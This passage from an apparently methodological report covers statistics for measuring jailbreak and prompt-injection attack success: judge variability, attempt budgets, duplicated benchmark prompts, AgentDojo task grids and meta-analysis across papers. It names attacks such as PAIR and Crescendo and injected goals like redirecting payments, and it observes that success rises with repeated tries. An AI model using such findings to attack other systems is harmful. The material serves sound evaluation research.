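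Resampling prompts widens the interval for a single model but can still give a precise comparison between models. GPT-5.4 mentioned a given leading brand 3.8% of the time (interval 3.0% to 4.7%), and GPT-5.5 mentioned it 4.4% of the time (3.5% to 5.3%). These intervals overlap heavily, but the interval for the difference of 0.59 percentage points was narrower, at 0.24 to 0.94, because both models answered the same prompts and much of the variation between prompts cancelled out.

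### Repeated verdicts from a judge

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this in *The Great Pretender*, using four attacks, five target models and two sizes of the safety classifier Llama Guard. They asked the judge for up to ten verdicts and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful".

Requiring ten verdicts of success in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. For the PAIR attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. If each verdict had independently had a 96% chance of being a success, the rate would have fallen to 66%. The judge's verdicts were evidently consistent for most responses and varied for the others.

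When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, the ten-verdict rate equalled the one-verdict rate in every case. Repeated verdicts then have a correlation of 1, so the extra nine add no information. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the success rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop was for the attack Crescendo, from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts required. The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as an increase in the one-verdict rate, so analysts should take this figure from the results section.

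The data from Monteuuis and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that a single verdict overstates attack success. If the judge flags a borderline response half the time, that response adds half a success to the count on average, so the one-verdict rate is an unbiased estimate of the average chance of a "harmful" verdict. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts is stricter and can reject real successes. A harmful response that the judge flags 90% of the time would pass all ten checks only 35% of the time.

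Rates that require ten verdicts therefore belong in a separate pool from rates that require one. A researcher who wants less noise under the same criterion can average the verdicts instead. The judge's temperature also affects $\rho$, because random verdicts add variation between runs of the same prompt. A noisy judge can make repeated runs look more independent while measuring success less accurately.

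### Five thousand trials or fifty

Monteuuis and colleagues report Wilson intervals that count each combination of prompt and random seed as one trial. In their appendix, they list 1,000 prompts and five seeds, which makes 5,000 trials. But in the main text, they attribute a 50-point spread between seeds partly to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", in which a single prompt changes the success rate by ten points.

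Ten prompts with five seeds each would make 50 pairs, so every success rate would be a multiple of 2%. The four rates in the main text's discussion of evaluation (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of 2%, as are nearly all the differences the main text reports. With 5,000 pairs, about half of these figures should round to odd numbers. The main results therefore probably come from ten prompts, although the larger number may apply to another experiment or a planned one.

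The table shows what this means for a rate of 80%. The last two rows put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula.

| Assumption | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 independent pairs | 5,000 | 78.9% to 81.1% |
| 50 independent pairs | 50 | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| 10 prompts, 5 seeds, $\rho=0.5$ | 16.7 | 56.2% to 92.6% |
| 10 prompts, 5 seeds, $\rho=1$ | 10 | 49.0% to 94.3% |

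The sample size matters more here than the correlation. But even if the 5,000 is correct, a $\rho$ of 0.5 would give a design effect of 3 and make the printed intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.7. Until the researchers clarify how many prompts they used, an analyst should assume ten.

### Why attempt budgets can't be converted

Differences between prompts also prevent a simple conversion between attempt budgets. If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. A published single-try rate averages over prompts with different values of $p$, so it can't simply be put into this formula for comparison with another paper's ten-try rate.

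For a single-try rate of 10%, the formula gives a ten-try rate of $1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%$. This is right only if every prompt has a 10% chance of success on each try. If one prompt in ten always succeeds and the others never do, the ten-try rate is still 10%.

Now suppose the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$. The mean is again 10%, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Most prompts have almost no chance of success, while a few nearly always succeed. The probability that ten tries on a random prompt all fail is

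$$\prod_{j=0}^{9}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}=\frac{0.9}{1}\times\frac{1.9}{2}\times\cdots\times\frac{9.9}{10}=0.74,$$

so the ten-try rate is 26%. Each factor is the chance that the next try fails when all earlier ones have failed. The first try succeeds 10% of the time. After one failure, the chance drops to 5%, and after two failures to 3.3%, because each failure makes it more likely that the prompt is a hard one.

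The simple formula overstates the $k$-try rate whenever prompts differ in their success rates, because extra tries on a prompt that has already succeeded add nothing. Used in reverse, the formula understates the single-try rate. Converting the 26% back to one try would give 3%, when the true rate is 10%.

The average and $\rho$ together don't determine the success rate over repeated tries either. Suppose 18.2% of prompts succeed 55% of the time and the rest never succeed. The average is again 10% and $\rho$ is again 0.5, but the ten-try rate is 18%, compared with 26% for the Beta distribution. After 1,000 tries, the Beta rate rises to 53%, while the two-group rate is still 18%. Long-run success depends on how many prompts have a tiny but nonzero chance of succeeding, and a few tries per prompt reveal little about that.

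### Predicting success at larger budgets

Feng and colleagues built a forecasting method, SABER, on the Beta model. It takes the number of successes for each request in a small test and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. For a large number of tries $k$, the model predicts

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k\approx1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that have never succeeded therefore shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. The version of SABER that usually did best starts from the success rate observed after $m$ tries and uses only $\alpha$ to extrapolate:

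$$\mathrm{ASR}_k\approx1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_m)\left(\frac mk\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In the main test, SABER used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries. The test covered 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. The 12 absolute errors average 1.66 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives the mean as 1.25. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%.

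Feng and colleagues compared SABER with a method that applies $1-(1-p)^k$ to each request's own observed rate and averages the results. That method had a mean error of 12.04 points, and its predictions were usually too low. If a request has no successes in 100 tries, the method predicts a success rate of zero for any number of tries. But a request with a true chance of 0.5% per try has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

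SABER's accuracy depends on the number of requests as well as the number of tries. Cutting the requests from 159 to 40 raised the mean error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with 159 requests, estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 50 tries per request were almost as precise as those from 1,000, so extra tries soon added little precision, as with the population rate.

The forecasts have limits that a small average error can hide. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the model predicts that the rate will eventually reach 100%. That prediction would fail in the two-group example. The model also assumes that tries are independent once the request is fixed, which doesn't hold for attacks that revise each attempt after seeing the previous response. And because Feng and colleagues count the judge's verdict as part of each try, false alarms accumulate. A judge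 that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses would mark 99% of requests as successes after 1,000 tries, even if the attack never worked.

An analyst who has only published rates can't fit the full model, but two budgets from the same experiment give an estimate of $\alpha$:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\ln\left[(1-\mathrm{ASR}_m)/(1-\mathrm{ASR}_k)\right]}{\ln(k/m)}.$$

For GPT-4.1-mini and one of the judges, Feng and colleagues report that the ADV-LLM attack succeeded on 66.9% of requests after 200 tries and 75.2% after 1,000, which gives $\hat\alpha=0.18$. Text augmentation rose from 83.3% to 92.6%, which gives 0.51. A larger $\alpha$ means that extra tries help more, although Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, contradicting their own formula. Text augmentation had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM with a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries, so even the ranking of two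 attacks can't be assumed to hold at a different number of tries.

With rates at two large budgets, an analyst can cautiously estimate the rate at a budget between them.

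## Prompts and tasks that resemble one another

Running each prompt only once avoids the correlation between repeated runs, but different prompts can also tend to succeed or fail together, for example because they paraphrase one request, use the same template, or share a topic. The design effect applies to these groups as it does to repeated runs, although someone has to decide which prompts belong together.

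### Duplicates in AdvBench

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The researchers wrote 50 instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed a language model five examples and asked for ten new ones. This method easily produces repetition. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of the instructions contain the word "bomb". A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially.

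Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the repetition by scoring the similarity of every pair of prompts. They called a prompt duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. Over 45% of AdvBench was duplicated at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99, where prompts are almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only 16% of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, was duplicated at 0.85.

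The effective sample size depends on both the share of prompts that have duplicates and the size of the groups they form. If all $m$ prompts in a group always have the same outcome, the variance of their total is $m^2$ times the variance of one outcome. The design effect for $n$ prompts is then $\sum m^2/n$, where a unique prompt counts as a group of one. Suppose 234 of AdvBench's 520 prompts (45%) have duplicates. If they form 117 pairs, the design effect is 1.45 and the effective sample size is 359. If they form 39 groups of six, the design effect is 3.25 and the effective sample size is 160.

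Counting each group of similar queries once can make the correction to an interval's width too small. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that 66 of their 200 queries fell into 28 groups, which leaves 162 distinct queries. They concluded that an interval for 200 independent queries would be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}=1.11$. That is correct if each group gets the same weight as a unique query. If all 200 queries count equally and the queries in each group always have the same outcome, the factor is at least 1.22. With equal weighting, the published 1.11 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 within groups.

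This correlation cannot be estimated from the text of the prompts alone. Golchin and Wetter argue that a group of duplicates represents a single malicious intent, so one response is enough to test it. This assumes a correlation of 1, but models can respond very differently to small changes in wording. Similarity scores can also miss the relevant content. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks that combine text and images, excluded one type of attack from its similarity check because the texts were nearly identical and the harmful content was mostly in the images.

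Duplicate requests affect the success rate as well as its margin of error, because a request that appears 20 times gets 20 times the weight of a unique one. Removing the copies would give a better estimate for a population of distinct requests, but the new rate wouldn't be directly comparable with published rates for the full set.

### Distinct prompts in shared categories

Later benchmarks tried to avoid duplicates from the start. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained of duplicated entries in existing datasets and made sure that each of their 100 harmful behaviours was unique. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) offers 313 prompts, with at least 50 in each category, and the researchers checked that the prompts were distinct.

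Distinct prompts can have correlated outcomes if they share a topic. JailbreakBench has ten categories of misuse. If each contained ten behaviours and outcomes within a category had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be $1+9\times0.1=1.9$, and the 100 behaviours would provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

As with the team that always writes on the same two topics, this correction is unnecessary if the ten categories are the only ones of interest, but it is needed for a claim about misuse in general, because the ten are then a sample from a larger set.

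### The clustered standard error

Researchers who have the outcome for each prompt don't need to guess the correlation. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that estimates it from the data:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i<j}d_{ci}\,d_{cj}}.$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error for $n$ prompts, and $d_{ci}$ is the score on prompt $i$ in cluster $c$ minus the average score. The sum covers every pair of prompts in the same cluster. A pair adds to the variance if both scores are above average or both are below, and reduces it if one is above and the other below.

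For success rates, the formula simplifies to almost exactly

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c(x_c-m_c\hat p)^2},$$

where cluster $c$ has $x_c$ successes in $m_c$ prompts. Suppose a researcher builds 100 prompts from 20 templates, five from each. An attack succeeds on four of the five prompts for ten of the templates and on one of the five for the other ten, so its overall rate is 50%. Each template should have had 2.5 successes, so each is off by 1.5. The clustered standard error is $\sqrt{20\times1.5^2}/100$, or 6.7 percentage points, while the ordinary formula gives 5.0.

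Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three evaluations with grouped questions. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains each mathematics question in several languages.

| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
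| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

If the clusters in each evaluation were the same size, these ratios would imply correlations of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.09 for RACE-H and 0.28 for MGSM. DROP also has the largest clusters, with an average of 16 questions per passage, compared with three for RACE-H. None of the three evaluations involves attacks, but MGSM's translations are the nearest equivalent to paraphrases of one harmful request. Their implied correlation of 0.28 is well below 1, the value Golchin and Wetter's argument would require.

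The formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. If all the prompts belonged to one cluster, the deviations would cancel and the clustered standard error would be zero. With few clusters, the standard error tends to be too small, so ten topic categories are barely enough.

### Several wordings of one attack

Trials can also share the wording of the attack. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested eight versions of a prompt injection attack on GPT-4o, with 20 trials each. The success rates were 0% for three versions and 10%, 40%, 70%, 100% and 100% for the others. The pooled rate was 64 out of 160, or 40.0%, with a Wilson interval of 32.7% to 47.7%.

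Rahman and Kim name three sources of variance in an attack success rate: the wording of the attack, differences between runs of the whole experiment, and the sampling of trials. They state that a Wilson interval captures only the last, so they present all their pooled rates as "descriptive". Their tables still include the intervals, so a reader who skips the methods section could easily mistake them for a measure of the full uncertainty.

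The published rates are enough to check how much the wording matters. Treating each version as a cluster gives a standard error of 14.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 if the trials were independent. The 160 trials are therefore about as precise as 11 independent ones. Even the larger standard error covers only variation among the versions these researchers might have written, since they didn't draw the eight at random.

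Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of a version that had succeeded in all 20 trials and ran each ten times. The paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points. Five paraphrases of another version that had always succeeded averaged 14%. Testing one wording, even many times, is therefore poor evidence of how well an attack works in general.

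Rahman and Kim cite two runs of the same configuration with 51 and 64 successes out of 160. The difference is 13 successes, or 8.1 percentage points, not the swing of about 13 points they report. If each version kept the success rate in the table, trial sampling would give each run a standard error of about 2.1 points. The observed difference is nearly three times the resulting standard error for the difference between two runs, which supports counting run-to-run variation as a separate source.

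### Crossed designs

Benchmarks for AI agents often pair every user task with every injected task, where an injected task is the action the attacker wants the agent to take. With $U$ user tasks and $A$ injected tasks, this produces a grid of $UA$ pairs. Pairs in the same row share a user task and pairs in the same column share an injected task, so dividing the pairs into separate clusters cannot capture all the dependence between them.

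The outcome of a pair can be written as the overall success rate plus an effect of the user task, an effect of the injected task and a remainder. These three parts have variances $\sigma_u^2$, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The remainder includes the randomness of the response and anything peculiar to that combination of tasks. Averaging over the grid averages $U$ user-task effects, $A$ injected-task effects and $UA$ remainders, so the variance of the observed rate is

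$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\sigma_u^2}{U}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{UA}.$$

Suppose a benchmark crosses 40 user tasks with 25 injected tasks, and the variance components are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single outcome when the success rate is 50%. The variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{0.05}{40}+\frac{0.10}{25}+\frac{0.10}{1000}=0.00125+0.00400+0.00010=0.00535.$$

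The standard error is 7.3 points, whereas 1,000 independent pairs would give 1.6. The 1,000 pairs therefore provide about as much information as 47 independent ones (0.25 / 0.00535). If the attack succeeded on 500 pairs, the plain Wilson interval would be 46.9% to 53.1%, while an effective sample size of 47 would give about 36% to 64%.

As the table shows, three quarters of the variance comes from having only 25 injected tasks, so adding more of them would reduce it much more than adding user tasks would.

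| Design | Pairs | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 user tasks × 25 injected tasks | 1,000 | 7.3 points | 47 |
| 80 user tasks × 25 injected tasks | 2,000 | 6.8 points | 53 |
| 40 user tasks × 50 injected tasks | 2,000 | 5.7 points | 76 |
| 1,000 pairs with no task in common | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1,000 |

Miller's clustered standard error handles only one grouping at a time, so it isn't enough for a grid. In the 40-by-25 example, clustering by user task would give about 3.7 points and clustering by injected task about 6.4. A researcher with all the outcomes can instead fit a mixed model with an effect for every user task and every injected task.

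The smaller figures are right for narrower claims. A company that is concerned only with these 25 injected tasks, but expects new user tasks, can drop the $\sigma_a^2/A$ term and use 3.7 points. If both sets of tasks are fixed, only the randomness of the responses remains, and the standard error is at most 1.0 point.

### The structure of AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced four simulated environments, each with its own user tasks and injected tasks. It pairs each user task with every injected task in the same environment, but with none from the others. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the injected task is to send money to the attacker. The original benchmark had 629 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900, and Chen and colleagues used 949 in *Learning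 to Inject*.

| Environment | User tasks | Injected tasks, 2024 | Pairs, 2024 | Pairs in the set of 949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Chen and colleagues still count 97 user tasks, so the 560 workspace pairs imply 14 injected tasks in that environment and 35 in all. Some user tasks are also very similar. *AutoDojo* (2026) lists two in the Slack environment that differ only in whether the to-do list belongs to Alice or Bob.

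To apply the formula to AgentDojo, an analyst calculates the variance for each environment, multiplies it by the square of that environment's share of the pairs, and sums the results. This treats the four environments as fixed. With the invented variance components from the 40-by-25 example, the standard error for the 949 pairs is 6.3 percentage points, and the effective sample size is about 63. The effective sample size for the original 629 pairs is about 50, so the 320 extra pairs add only as much information as about 13 independent pairs would.

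Both papers calculated their intervals as if all pairs were independent. Debenedetti and colleagues report a success rate of 47.69% against GPT-4o, plus or minus 3.90 points, which is the Wald interval for 629 independent trials. Chen and colleagues report 58.00% for their attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a Wilson interval of 54.79% to 61.06%. With an effective sample size of 63, that Wilson interval would be wider, at about 46% to 69%.

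Chen and colleagues say that the outcomes follow a Poisson binomial distribution, which still requires independence. That is defensible for a claim about these 949 pairs, but it doesn't justify applying the printed interval to new tasks. The same limit applies to their McNemar's tests, which compare two attacks pair by pair.

The wider interval is only an illustration, because the true variance components for AgentDojo may be quite different. There is some evidence that attack success depends on the injected task. Debenedetti and colleagues designed these tasks to need anywhere from one to 20 steps, and found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. They also released all the outputs of the models they tested in 2024, so anyone can estimate the components for those models.

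### What a published summary reveals

Readers without the outcomes can often still find out how many templates, categories or distinct tasks a paper used. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, gives the ID number of every AgentDojo task in its tests of adaptive attacks. Its 80 pairs come from three grids of user tasks by injected tasks (5 by 4, 3 by 4 and 8 by 6), so they involve only 16 user tasks and 14 injected tasks.

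These numbers limit the effective sample size even when the variance components are unknown. For equal clusters, it lies between the number of clusters and the number of prompts. For a single grid, it can't be lower than the smaller of $U$ and $A$, because in the worst case all the variance comes from the scarcer kind of task. By the same reasoning, the effective sample size is between 12 and 80 for the pairs in *SecPO*, and between 30 and 949 for the larger AgentDojo set. These ranges are wide, but they show that a margin of error that treats every pair as independent could be far too small.

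A table of success rates by template or category is even more useful. Readers need only the number of successes and prompts in each cluster to calculate the standard error with the simplified clustered formula, as with the eight versions in Rahman and Kim's table. For a grid, they would need the rate for each user task and each injected task, which means 65 numbers for the 40-by-25 example instead of 1,000 outcomes. Miller suggests that papers at least report the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

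How researchers removed duplicates is worth checking, because the criterion may be very weak. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) removed only exact copies from its source datasets, including AdvBench, so paraphrases remain. *PHANTOM* groups prompts by similarity and reports a redundancy rate, the percentage of prompts beyond the first in each group. A rate of 30% among 1,000 prompts would mean 700 groups, but readers would also need the group sizes to calculate a design effect.

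## Several papers using one benchmark

Models that pool separate papers assume that each paper adds independent information. Attack papers often reuse the same prompts, target models and judges, so an error in one paper's rate may recur in others, and ten such papers may provide little more evidence than two.

### What separate papers share

If a benchmark contains unusually easy requests, every paper that uses it will tend to report a high success rate. Different benchmarks can also share prompts. For example, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took some of its 160 questions from AdvBench and some from another existing set.

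Papers that test the same target model all measure that model's particular weaknesses, and papers that use the same judge tend to mislabel the same kinds of response. Chu and colleagues ran 17 attacks on one set of questions and scored the responses with one GPT-4 judge, so the judge's mistakes can affect all 17 rates.

Some papers also copy comparison rates from an earlier publication instead of rerunning the experiment, as Chen and colleagues did for two attacks in *Learning to Inject*. If two papers print the same copied rate, an analyst should count it once because it comes from a single measurement.

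Copied baselines also make results from different papers correlated. Suppose ten papers each test a different defence and report how far it lowered the success rate from the same copied baseline. If that baseline was too high by chance, all ten defences look better than they are. When every rate has the same variance $s^2$, each reduction has variance $2s^2$, and any two reductions have covariance $s^2$ because they share the baseline, so their correlation is 0.5. The equivalent in medical trials is a shared control group, which *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) lists as a source of dependence in meta-analysis.

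### The variance of an average of correlated rates

Suppose $k$ papers each report a rate with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of the rates have correlation $c$. The variance of their sum is $k\sigma^2+k(k-1)c\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-c}{k}+c\right].$$

For ten papers with $c=0.6$, the bracket is $0.04+0.6=0.64$. Since $1/0.64\approx1.6$, the ten papers provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. If each paper's estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the average has a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 1.6 points for ten independent papers.

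| Papers | Equivalent independent papers, $c=0.6$ | Standard error, $c=0.6$ | Standard error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 1.25 | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 1.47 | 4.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.56 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 1.66 | 3.9 points | 0.5 points |

Adding papers shrinks the first term in the bracket but not the second, because all the papers share that part of the error. With $c=0.6$, any number of papers is worth at most $1/0.6\approx1.67$ independent ones.

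The value 0.6 is only an illustration. If two papers run the same attack on the same model with the same prompts, the second is in effect a rerun of the first, so $c$ equals the correlation between repeated runs. The studies of repeated runs suggested values from about 0.25 to 0.95. If the papers test different models, $c$ is probably lower, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. The correlation from shared prompts matters only for claims about a population of prompts, not about the benchmark itself.

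A judge's bias doesn't average out either. By Gao's figures, the HarmBench classifier would overstate the success rate by 7.6 points, and the average would be just as far off however many papers used it on similar responses. The variance formula doesn't include this error, since a bias shifts every result in the same direction without making the results vary.

Chu and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 640 responses and found 94.84% agreement, which leaves 33 disagreements. If these were evenly split between false alarms and missed successes, the attack success rate it measured on the sample would be right. If all 33 were false alarms, the rate would be 5.2 points too high. We can't tell from the agreement figure alone which case holds, and adding more papers that use the same judge wouldn't help.

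### Shared errors and real differences between papers

Hedges writes each estimate as a true value plus an error:

$$y_i=\theta_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

$I^2$ and the between-paper variance $\tau^2$ describe differences between the true values $\theta_i$, while $c$ is the correlation between the errors $\varepsilon_i$. Papers can have very different true rates and still have correlated errors, for example if they test different models on the same unusually easy prompts.

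Shared errors make papers agree more closely than independent ones would, which can hide real differences. Suppose the true rates of ten papers have a standard deviation of 3 points, each paper has a standard error of 5 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The observed rates will then have an average variance of

$$3^2+5^2(1-0.6)=19.$$

In a standard analysis, the expected variance from sampling error alone is 25. The analysis would typically estimate both $\tau^2$ and $I^2$ as zero and give the average a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct standard error is $\sqrt{9/10+16}=4.1$ points. A low $I^2$ among papers on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that they have estimated the true rate precisely.

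The correlation matters less when true rates differ a lot. If their standard deviation were 20 points instead of 3, the correct standard error would be 7.5 points and the standard analysis would give about 6.4.

True values can also be correlated, as in Hedges's example of studies from the same laboratory. Papers that test the same model may have similar true attack success rates because the model's vulnerability affects all of them. If eight of ten papers test the same two models, the variation between papers mostly reflects those two models and may understate how much vulnerability varies across models.

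### One estimate per benchmark

The simplest remedy is to combine the results from all papers on the same benchmark into one estimate, then pool the benchmark estimates. Suppose 12 papers use four benchmarks, and the analyst gives every paper equal weight.

| Benchmark | Rates in three papers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, 32%, 34% | 32% |
| 2 | 50%, 52%, 54% | 52% |
| 3 | 40%, 44%, 45% | 43% |
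| 4 | 60%, 62%, 67% | 63% |

The overall average is 47.5%. Treating the 12 papers as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval of about 40% to 55%. Treating the four benchmark averages as the data gives a standard error of 6.6 points. With four averages, the $t$ distribution has three degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.18, so the 95% interval is about 27% to 68%.

This method requires no estimate of $c$, because the spread of the benchmark averages already includes each benchmark's shared error. It requires a rule for combining papers, which the analyst should choose before seeing the results. Fisher and Tipton (2015), in *robumeta*, object that averaging loses information. For example, the averages can't show whether papers with a more lenient judge reported higher rates on the same benchmark.

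The bigger problem is the small number of benchmarks. The t multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 with five benchmarks, 4.30 with three and 12.71 with two, and with only one, the spread between benchmarks can't be estimated.

### Multilevel models and crossed groups

A multilevel model keeps every paper and adds an effect for its benchmark. On the log-odds scale, the estimate from paper $i$ on benchmark $b$ is

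$$y_{bi}=\mu+a_b+u_{bi}+e_{bi}.$$

Here $a_b$ is the benchmark's effect, $u_{bi}$ is the paper's own departure from it, and $e_{bi}$ is sampling error. If every paper uses the whole benchmark, $a_b$ also includes the error from that benchmark's choice of prompts, since all its papers share that error. The model can include explanatory variables that differ between papers, such as the judge or the attempt budget. A single average per benchmark would hide those differences.

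The model has to estimate how much benchmarks differ, which is hard to do well with only a handful of them. Even if each benchmark's true effect were known exactly, a 95% interval for the variance between benchmarks would run from 0.27 to 39.5 times the estimate with three benchmarks. With ten, it would run from 0.47 to 3.3 times the estimate, which is more useful but still imprecise.

The model also assumes *nesting*, meaning that each paper belongs to one benchmark and that papers on different benchmarks share nothing that would correlate their results. This assumption fails when papers on AdvBench and papers on HarmBench test the same Llama 2 model with the same judge. Grouping by benchmark then leaves out the correlation from the shared model and judge, and grouping by model instead would leave out the correlation from shared prompts.

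An analyst can add separate effects for benchmark, target model and judge, as with the grid of user tasks and injected tasks. But if every paper on one benchmark judges attacks with a keyword rule and every paper on another uses a trained classifier, the data can't separate the benchmark's effect from the judge's. Estimating all three effects requires many papers and several combinations of benchmark, model and judge.

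Economists have the same difficulty with country data. Bom and Rachinger (2024), in *Accounting for sample overlap in economics meta-analyses*, describe studies that reuse one country's data, either alone or in a panel with other countries. Grouping by study misses this overlap, and grouping by country is impossible because a panel covers several countries.

### Robust variance estimation

Hedges, Tipton and Johnson introduced another approach, robust variance estimation, in 2010. It calculates the standard error from how far the papers in each group fall from the overall average, without requiring anyone to know the correlations within the group. For an average with weights $w_i$, the basic formula is

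$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sqrt{\sum_b\left(\sum_{i\in b}w_i(y_i-\hat\mu)\right)^2}.$$

This has the same form as the clustered standard error for prompts, with benchmarks as the clusters and papers in place of prompts.

For the 12 papers above, the formula gives a standard error of 5.7 points. Hedges multiplies the variance by $m/(m-1)$ for $m$ groups, which raises the standard error to 6.6 points. Using one average per benchmark gives the same result. The two methods agree exactly here because every benchmark has three equally weighted papers.

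The weights can come from a rough guess about the correlations, called a working model. A wrong guess makes the average less precise but doesn't invalidate the standard error if there are enough groups. *Meta-Analysis with Robust Variance Estimation* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2022) extends the range of working models.

The original method relies on many groups, because one group's deviations are a poor estimate of its variance. In the simulations that Fisher and Tipton summarise, intervals for an average had adequate coverage with as few as ten studies, but intervals for the effect of an explanatory variable needed more than 40. Each study in those simulations was one independent group. For attack papers, the comparable number is the number of benchmarks, so fifty papers on three benchmarks count as three groups.

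Later corrections help when there are few groups. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2014) tested six corrected estimators, because earlier simulations had found that the uncorrected tests often produced far too many false positives. The best one adjusts both the deviations and the degrees of freedom. R packages such as robumeta and clubSandwich apply corrections of this kind.

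According to Fisher and Tipton, the corrected method works if there are more than four degrees of freedom. An average over $m$ equally weighted benchmarks has $m-1$, so it needs at least six benchmarks. Uneven weights reduce the degrees of freedom. If one of ten benchmarks has half the total weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the correction gives only about 3.2 when the weights reflect precision. A literature dominated by one popular benchmark could therefore have too few degrees of freedom even if it used ten benchmarks.

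### Assumed correlations and overlapping samples

With fewer than six benchmarks, an analyst can supply the correlations between papers instead of estimating them. The analyst uses them to fill in a covariance matrix, which has each paper's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of papers elsewhere. If two papers on the same benchmark have standard errors $s_i$ and $s_j$ and the supplied correlation is $c$, their covariance is $c\,s_is_j$.

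Robumeta uses a similar matrix as its working model, with a default correlation of 0.8. Hedges found that estimates of the between-study variance often change little when the assumed correlation changes. The assumed correlation is therefore less of a concern when the matrix only sets the weights, but it matters a lot when the standard error is also calculated from the matrix. For the ten papers with standard errors of 5 points, the average has a standard error of 2.6 points with $c=0.2$ and 4.5 with $c=0.8$. An analyst should therefore report results for several values of $c$.

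Bom and Rachinger calculate the correlations from the number of observations that studies share. If studies A and B have $N_A$ and $N_B$ observations, of which $C$ appear in both, the covariance of their estimates is approximately

$$C\times\frac{s_A}{\sqrt{N_B}}\times\frac{s_B}{\sqrt{N_A}}.$$

Dividing the covariance by $s_As_B$ gives a correlation of $C/\sqrt{N_AN_B}$. In one of their examples, two studies used 25 and 19 years of American data and shared 19 years, so the correlation was 0.87. The method then gives less weight to studies whose data also appear in other studies.

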